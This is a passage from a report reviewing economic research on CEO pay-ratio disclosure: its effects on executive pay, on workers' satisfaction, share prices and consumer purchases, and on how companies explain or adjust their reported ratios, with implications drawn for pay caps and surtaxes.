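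High-ratio companies also include many retailers and restaurant chains, which the pandemic affected very differently from software companies and banks. The 2018 tax change mattered most where executives earned far more than $1 million, but an earlier study found no sign that it reduced executives' pay, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Adjusting the ratio before anyone sees it

A 2025 study by Chase Potter and Zhonghua Zhang of Washington State University finds that companies began to adjust their pay ratios before they had to publish them. Companies that sell directly to consumers responded most, as did those with younger chief executives, who have longer careers ahead in which a bad reputation could hurt them. Potter and Zhang summarise the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pay-Ratio Mandate Has Helped Bridge the CEO-Worker Pay Gap*.

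Some of these companies may have limited bonuses or raised wages. Others, Potter and Zhang warn, may have made cosmetic changes that improved the reported ratio without changing the real gap. The rule leaves room for this by letting companies choose a date, a measure of pay and a sampling method. Companies did not have to publish median pay before 2018, so any such study must estimate the earlier ratios, which makes it hard to distinguish real changes from cosmetic ones.

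### Whether the findings conflict

The three results conflict less than they seem to, because each team measured something different. Potter and Zhang find that pay ratios narrowed, while Chang and co-authors' result concerns chief executives' pay. A company can narrow its ratio without cutting its chief executive's pay if its median employee's pay rises. If some companies adjusted before 2017, a comparison within 2017 would miss that part of the response.

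Slower pay growth at high-ratio companies is also consistent with an unchanged average in the first year. If pay at the high-ratio half of companies grew two percentage points a year more slowly than it otherwise would, and the other half did not react, average pay would be only 1% lower after one year. Large swings in individual awards could easily hide that difference. After five years, average pay would be about 5% lower.

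The researchers disagree about what the weaker incentives mean. Chang and co-authors see a cost to shareholders, because executives gain less from raising the share price. Dasgupta and colleagues see a partial benefit, because executives gain less from making the company bigger. Both effects could be real, and neither study shows which is larger.

Disclosure has not stopped the general rise in executive pay, which continued through 2025. Pay might have risen faster without the rule, but any restraint it created was too weak to offset rising share prices and boards' other reasons for paying more.

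### City managers in California

Publishing pay had a stronger effect on public officials. In 2010 the Los Angeles Times revealed that the small Californian city of Bell was paying its city manager, who runs the administration, nearly $800,000 a year. California then required all its cities to report their salaries for publication online. Some cities had already published theirs, which gave the economist Alexandre Mas a comparison group. In a 2017 study, Mas found that top managers' pay fell by about 7% in cities publishing for the first time, relative to the others, and that managers there became 75% more likely to quit.

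Cuts were larger for managers whose pay had been high, but not for those whose pay had been high for a city of that size and wealth. If publicity had helped voters find waste, the second group should have taken the largest cuts. Mas concludes that the public disliked large salaries in general. Outrage over pay may therefore be a poor way to remove rent, because it can cut the pay of a manager who is worth the money as much as that of one who is not.

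The effect was probably larger for city managers than it would be for chief executives, because city managers' employers answer to voters rather than to shareholders who may be getting rich. The salaries were also new information in many cities, whereas American companies had published chief executives' pay for decades before they added the ratio.

### Workers' wages

There is much less evidence that pay-ratio disclosure raises workers' wages, and little reason to expect it to, since a large company can narrow its ratio far more cheaply by cutting the chief executive's pay than by raising wages. Other kinds of pay transparency have sometimes held wages down. Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson studied American state laws that protect workers who discuss their pay with colleagues, and found that wages fell by about 2%. When workers can compare pay, a raise for one leads others to ask for the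 same, so the employer has more reason to refuse the first request. A company's published median pay is less useful to a worker asking for a raise than a colleague's salary, so disclosing it may have little effect on wages either way.

Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 workers have had to publish the gap between men's and women's pay. Jack Blundell, Emma Duchini and their co-authors found that the requirement closed about a fifth of the gap, mainly because men's wages grew more slowly. Employers that want to narrow a pay ratio can likewise do so more cheaply by restraining higher pay than by raising lower pay.

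Britain's pay-ratio rule is hard to evaluate because companies had to publish their first ratios in 2020, just as the pandemic began. Many chief executives gave up salary or bonuses for a few months, and the state paid much of the wages of millions of furloughed workers. Ratios fell at many companies and rose again afterwards, but these changes are weak evidence of the effect of disclosure.

### How disclosure can raise executive pay

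Publishing what each executive earns can also push pay up, because boards set pay by comparison with other companies. Suppose ten companies pay their chief executives $5 million, $6 million and so on up to $14 million. Once the figures are public, the five below the median of $9.5 million each raise their chief executive's pay to that level. The average then rises 13%, from $9.5 million to $10.75 million, and the median rises to $9.75 million, which puts the same five companies below the median again.

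Executives can also use the figures. One who learns that a rival company pays $3 million more has a better argument for a raise and knows where to look for another job. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach argue that disclosure can also raise pay because closer scrutiny makes the job less pleasant and dismissal more likely, so a company may have to pay more to fill it.

Several studies have found such increases. *Does Sensationalism Affect Executive Compensation?* cites research by Park, Nelson and Huson and later work by Gipper and others in which executives' pay rose after new disclosure rules. Mas studied the American laws that first made companies publish their top executives' pay in the 1930s, and found that disclosure did not reduce chief executives' pay and, if anything, raised it relative to that of other high earners. New disclosure rules often coincide with changes in taxes or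 corporate governance, so disclosure may not explain all of these increases.

The pay ratio gives boards and executives little new information to use in setting pay, because the chief executive's pay was already public. Chief executives could still use a low ratio to argue for a raise. One whose ratio is 80 to 1 when competitors' ratios are 200 to 1 can ask for much more and still look modest.

The risk is greater at private companies, which mostly do not publish what their executives earn. Both federal surtax bills would cover large private companies. If those companies had to publish their ratios and the underlying pay, their executives could compare their pay for the first time. A surtax does not require publication, since companies could report their ratios confidentially on their tax returns.

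## How workers, investors and customers react to published pay ratios

A published pay ratio gives a board reason to restrain executive pay only if somebody might react to the ratio. Workers could put in less effort, investors could sell their shares or vote against the executives' pay, and customers could buy elsewhere. Researchers have found signs of all three reactions after American companies published their first ratios in 2018. But workers' satisfaction with their own pay seems to have risen on average, and share prices fell only temporarily.

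### Workers at companies with high ratios

Boone, Starkweather and White (2024), in *The Saliency of the CEO Pay Ratio*, use reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously. After companies published high ratios, their employees became less satisfied with their pay and more critical of the chief executive, compared with employees at companies with lower ratios. The drop in pay satisfaction was visible within 15 days.

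An earlier draft, *Spinning the CEO pay ratio disclosure* (2022), gives the size of the effects. It defines a high ratio as one in the top quarter, which meant 150 to 1 or more in the first year. It compares each company's ratings in the year before disclosure with those in the year after, weighting low-ratio companies to resemble high-ratio ones in size, profitability and debt. Disapproval of the chief executive rose by 1.7 percentage points more at high-ratio companies, or about one extra reviewer in 60. Sales per employee at high-ratio companies were 3.1% lower than at comparable low-ratio ones, after allowing for the previous year's difference.

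Two checks suggest that employees reacted to the published number and not just to the pay gap behind it. Companies whose financial year ended between June and November did not have to publish a ratio in the first round, and employees at those that later reported high ratios did not react this way that year. About a fifth of companies had published their total wage bill before the rule, so their workers could have estimated the ratio, yet they reacted about as strongly as workers at other companies.

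The productivity result is less certain. Sales per employee also fall when customers buy less, and the effect was strongest in industries such as retail, restaurants and banking, where staff deal with the public. Boone and her co-authors think unhappy employees served customers less well, but some customers may have stayed away because of the ratio. The effect also looks large compared with the change in opinion. At a company with 10,000 employees and sales of $300,000 per employee, a 3.1% drop would be $93 million a year in sales.

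### Workers' satisfaction on average

In *CEO Pay Ratio Disclosures and Changes in Employee Pay Satisfaction*, an article in Management Science, Mary Ellen Carter, Lisa LaViers, Jason Sandvik and Da Xu also use Glassdoor ratings but find that satisfaction with pay rose after disclosure. Companies published their first ratios at different times between February 2018 and January 2019, so the study can compare those that had just published with those that had not. Its *Internet Appendix for CEO Pay Ratio Disclosures* covers 1,360 companies and puts the increase at roughly 0.04 to 0.06 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reviewer in 20 giving an extra star.

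Vinopal reports in *Disclosing CEO-to-worker pay ratios made employees happier with their compensation* that the average pay rating rose from 3.31 to 3.39 in a year. Disclosure probably did not cause all of that increase, because ratings of work-life balance also rose over the same period, from 3.23 to 3.28, and a pay ratio gives workers no obvious reason to feel better about their hours.

LaViers told Vinopal that most workers believe they are underpaid, partly because they judge their colleagues' pay from job advertisements, salary websites and the cars in the company car park. The published median was much lower than many had expected, so they felt better about their own pay. Satisfaction rose most at companies with low median pay and at those whose workers had little other information about pay. Ratings within each company also became slightly more alike, as one would expect if employees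 had started comparing their pay with the same figure.

A full-time American employee of a company with many part-time or foreign workers will usually earn more than the median, so the good news might have resulted only from how the rule counts people. But Carter and colleagues find a similar increase when they leave out companies with mostly foreign staff, and when they leave out reviews by managers. Another weakness of their comparison is that more than three-quarters of the companies had published by the end of April 2018, so the later estimates depend heavily on a minority with unusual financial years.

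### Whether both results can hold

Both findings could be true because Boone and her co-authors measure a difference between two groups of companies, while Carter and colleagues measure an average across all of them. Suppose a quarter of companies have high ratios. Either of these patterns would raise the average rating by 0.05 points:

| Change in pay rating | Low-ratio companies | High-ratio companies | Average | Gap between the groups |
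|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at high-ratio companies become less satisfied | +0.08 | −0.04 | +0.05 | 0.12 |
| Workers everywhere become more satisfied | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.05 | 0.04 |

In the second case, a high ratio makes workers less satisfied than they would have been with a low one, but nobody's satisfaction falls.

This explanation doesn't fit low-paying companies well. Carter and colleagues find the largest gains where median pay is low, but low median pay also makes a high ratio more likely. A company with median pay of $35,000 reaches a ratio of 150 to 1 when it pays its chief executive $5.25 million. At $78,600, the average median pay in the sample used by Boone and colleagues, the chief executive would have to be paid $11.8 million. So many of the companies where Carter and colleagues find the largest gains should be among those where Boone and colleagues find relative losses.

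Workers in the Boone study reacted only to surprisingly high ratios. The researchers predicted each company's ratio from its industry, size, local wages and other characteristics, and found that pay ratings fell only with the part of the ratio they could not predict. If a restaurant chain pays what restaurants usually pay, its ratio may be high without shocking its workers, who could still be pleased to learn that they earn more than the median.

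The two studies still imply opposite reactions at a company whose median pay is surprisingly low, because a low median makes workers feel better paid but also makes the ratio surprisingly high. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare companies that have the same median pay but pay their chief executives very different amounts. Until then, the distinction between averages and differences shows that both results can be true, but does not fully explain them.

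### When high pay motivates

Learning about a boss's pay can also make people work harder. Cullen and Perez-Truglia, in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, ran an experiment with 2,060 employees of a large company in Southeast Asia, many of whom badly misjudged their managers' salaries. According to Fortune (2023), employees who learned that their managers earned more than expected worked longer hours and made more sales, because they saw what a promotion could bring. Learning that colleagues at their own level earned more had the opposite effect.

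This fits tournament theory, but the motivation came from jobs the employees could hope to get. A pay ratio compares workers with the person whose job they are least likely to get, so it probably offends them more than it motivates them.

### Share prices when the first ratios came out

Siegel, Yihui Pan, Elena Pikulina and Tracy Wang studied about 2,300 companies that published their first pay ratios in 2018 (summarised in Siegel, 2022, *Do Equity Markets Care About Income Inequality?*). A ratio one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies, lowered the share price by 0.42% over seven days relative to what market movements would predict. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $42 million, more than twice what most large companies pay a chief executive in a year.

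Investors might have sold because they expected trouble with staff or customers, or because they disliked owning unequal companies. To separate these explanations, the researchers estimated how much people in each state dislike inequality from the state's voting patterns and redistributive policies. Prices fell more when a company's shareholders lived in states that seemed more averse to inequality. Where the company operated, and so who its workers and customers were, made little difference. Institutional investors with stronger social preferences also cut their holdings of high-ratio companies more than other institutions did.

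Boone and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the price fall. They found lower returns over seven days, but the effect disappeared when they accounted for company characteristics and industry, and they found no effect over three days. Companies publish the ratio in the same document as their other pay figures and proposals for the annual meeting, so it is hard to isolate the market's reaction to the ratio.

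### Later disclosures

Kumar, Tran and Zhang (2026), in *Learning About Income Inequality*, follow 2,411 companies through 2023. They also find that high-ratio companies' share prices fell at first, but the fall began to reverse after about 100 trading days. By the third and fourth annual disclosures, share prices rose when companies reported high ratios. The investors who seemed most averse to inequality sold first and returned fastest.

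Kumar and colleagues conclude that investors learned to see a high ratio as a sign of a talented manager. High-ratio companies had higher profit margins, more stable profits and better returns on their assets. Stock analysts had been too pessimistic about these companies, so their earnings beat forecasts more often. A trading strategy that exploited the market's slow response would have earned over 8% a year more than its risk could explain.

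Dislike of inequality cannot explain an extra 8% in returns. If some investors refuse to own a share, its price falls and whoever buys it earns a higher return, so higher returns after a fall are not in themselves evidence of talent. But the fall here was only 0.42%, which would raise the return on a $100 share that pays $5 a year from 5% to 5.02%. The investors who disliked inequality most were also buying the shares back.

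Success may instead cause the high ratio. Boards pay executives more when a company is doing well, which would raise profitable companies' ratios even if their managers were ordinary. Kumar and colleagues control for size, industry and a measure of managerial ability, but these controls cannot fully rule out this explanation. Before the rule, *Rethinking Measurement of Pay Disparity and its Relation to Firm Performance* (Rouen, 2017) found no significant relation between accounting performance and the ratio of chief executives' pay to average employee pay, but it did find worse performance where the pay gap was wider than a company's circumstances could explain.

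### The rule itself

*Influential Information Supply or Just a Modern Pillory?* (Delic and Schäfer, 2025) examines how share prices moved on days when the pay-ratio disclosure rule became more likely. Prices fell overall, and they fell further at companies that investors expected to report high ratios. They fell less where the chief executive's pay depended little on performance. Delic and Schäfer think investors expected publicity to hurt companies in general but to improve badly designed pay at some.

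Israeli bank shares, by contrast, rose on news of the pay cap. The cap was certain to cut the banks' pay bill, while publishing pay ratios brought companies bad publicity without guaranteeing any savings.

### Experiments with investors

Kelly and Seow (2016), in *Investor Reactions to Company Disclosure of High CEO Pay*, asked MBA students in Singapore to judge a company as investors. One group read that its chief executive earned about the industry average, and a second read that the pay was well above average. A third group read about the same high pay and also that the pay ratio was above average, while the median worker's pay was normal for the industry.

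High pay alone had only a weak effect on how fair the students thought the pay was, and it made them think the company could attract and keep a good chief executive. When they also saw the ratio, they thought the pay was clearly less fair, and this made the company seem a worse investment, without a matching increase in how well they thought it could attract talent. But the students had no money at stake, and a professional investor who thought the pay was unfair might still buy the shares.

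A high ratio can even help a chief executive. In an experiment described in IR Magazine, non-professional investors who had seen the pay ratio reacted much less negatively when managers blamed others in the company for poor results. The researchers suggest that the ratio makes the chief executive seem uniquely important, and so more believable.

### Shareholder votes

American shareholders' votes on executive pay are only advisory, and evidence is mixed on whether pay ratios affect them. A 2021 study by Steven Crawford, Karen Nelson and Brian Rountree, cited in Bozos, Chen and colleagues' *Do Consumers Care about Pay Inequality?*, found more opposition at companies with large ratios, particularly where institutions owned much of the stock. A paper by Knust and Oesch, cited by Boone and colleagues, found no relation between ratios and votes among very small companies.

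The two results may differ because they come from different companies. Large institutions have staff who study pay before they vote, but they give small companies less attention. A few more votes against a pay package seldom matter much, because shareholders approve most packages by wide margins and a board can legally ignore a defeat.

### What customers say and what they buy

In experiments by Bhavya Mohan, Michael Norton and their co-authors, people were less willing to buy from a retailer with a pay ratio of 1,000 to 1 than from one with a ratio of 5 to 1 or 60 to 1, because they thought its wages were less fair. In one experiment, the high-ratio retailer had to halve its price to make as good an impression as a low-ratio retailer charging full price.

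These experiments showed people the ratio just before they answered. In a shop, customers see the price and the brand, but few know what the manufacturer's chief executive earns. People may also tell a researcher they would avoid an unfair company and then buy from it anyway.

Bozos and colleagues study what 63,619 American households bought from four months before the first pay-ratio disclosures to four months after. They compare similarly priced products of the same kind, such as two brands of candy, that the same household had been buying. After the maker of one product published a high ratio, the household's spending on it fell by 4.9% relative to the other. Households bought fewer units, and prices hardly changed.

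The pattern is consistent with customers reacting to publicity. Spending fell more when newspapers or Twitter users had mentioned the ratio, in counties with a local newspaper, and where the brand's name was similar to the company's, as with Colgate toothbrushes and Colgate-Palmolive. It also fell more in counties with a higher share of Democratic voters. The researchers found no fall when they ran the analysis as if the disclosures had happened a year earlier.

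But 4.9% is surprisingly large. If only one shopper in ten knew about a company's ratio, those shoppers would have had to cut their spending on its products by about half to produce that drop. The high-ratio products also came from only 64 companies, so a few failed promotions or lost supermarket contracts could affect thousands of products at once. The percentage is also uncertain because of how the study measures spending. Households bought a given product in only about one month in five, so the study uses the logarithm of spending plus one dollar to include the months with no purchase. A change in that logarithm does not convert directly into a percentage change in sales.

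Other evidence fits poorly with a lasting fall in sales of this size. A company with $1 billion in sales that earns 40 cents on each extra dollar of sales would lose about $20 million in profit a year, and its share price should fall mainly because of that loss. Siegel and his co-authors found no sign of that, and Kumar and colleagues found that high-ratio companies became more attractive to investors over time. Sales of the affected products stopped falling by the fourth month, when the study ends, so customers may soon have returned to their usual brands.

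### How companies explain high ratios

Companies can add their own comments to the required figures. LaViers, Sandvik and Xu read the first disclosures of S&P 1500 companies and found that 65% gave more information than the rule required, according to Tulane University's *Researchers say stakeholders respond to voluntary CEO pay ratio disclosures*. The share was above 80% among companies with ratios over 238 and 54% among those with ratios of 44 or less.

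Some companies gave useful explanations of their ratios. Marathon Petroleum reported a ratio of 935 to 1, while Valero, another oil refiner, reported 108 to 1. Marathon pointed out that it also owned the Speedway convenience stores, where many employees worked part-time, and that its ratio without the retail staff was 156 to 1. Universal Corp., a tobacco company, had a ratio of 2,429 to 1 because its median employee was a seasonal worker in the Philippines. Without such workers, the company said, the ratio would be 206 to 1.

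Other companies mostly praised themselves. Boone and colleagues listed 98 words that companies used to present their pay or treatment of staff favorably, and found at least one in 21% of disclosures. Wynn Resorts, whose ratio was 909 to 1, wrote about its "talented and dedicated employees". High-ratio companies were 9.7 percentage points more likely to use such language, and their disclosures were about 50 words longer. Companies with low-paid workers tended to praise their employees, and those with highly paid chief executives tended to praise the chief executive.

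Employees' ratings of their pay fell further at high-ratio companies that used flattering language, although those companies may have chosen it because they expected trouble. A good record on employee relations reduced both the rise in disapproval of the chief executive and the loss of productivity, but not the fall in satisfaction with pay.

Among high-ratio companies, share prices reacted well to specific information, such as an alternative ratio or a description of the median employee, and badly to standard disclaimers. LaViers notes that companies with nothing good to say probably stayed silent. The better reaction may therefore reflect the facts Marathon could report, in which case another company could not get the same result by copying its approach.

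In the second year, high-ratio companies were also 12 percentage points more likely than others to choose a new median employee, and the median pay they reported rose by almost 10% more. Many had ordinary reasons, such as an acquisition or the old median employee leaving. But among the companies that chose a new median employee, 24% of those with high ratios gave no reason, compared with 10% of the others. Median pay rose more when companies gave no reason, which suggests that some chose the new employee to lower the ratio.

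### Which reactions matter for a cap or a surtax

Most of these reactions depend on publicity. If companies reported their ratios only on confidential tax returns, customers would have nothing to react to, and workers would not learn the median wage. A cap that narrowed the pay gap without publicity might do little to improve morale, because workers at high-ratio companies became relatively less satisfied only after the ratios were published. The studies measure changes after disclosure, so they cannot rule out that resentment was already lowering effort before 2018.

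A cap might not end the embarrassment of publishing a high pay ratio, because workers reacted to ratios that were high compared with other companies' or with what they expected. If the law limited every company to 100 to 1, a ratio of 95 to 1 might start to look bad.

Investors' reactions are more directly relevant to a cap or tax, because either would change what shareholders pay. A surtax of $300 million would give them a financial reason to vote against a pay package, whatever they thought of inequality. If Kumar and colleagues are right that high ratios reflect talent, a cap would also cost shareholders money. However, their evidence does not show whether high ratios reflect talented managers or companies that were already doing well.

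The most useful warning about a surtax is that companies changed their choice of median employee when the only reward was a less embarrassing pay ratio. Under a surtax on profits, the same change could save a company $100 million a year.
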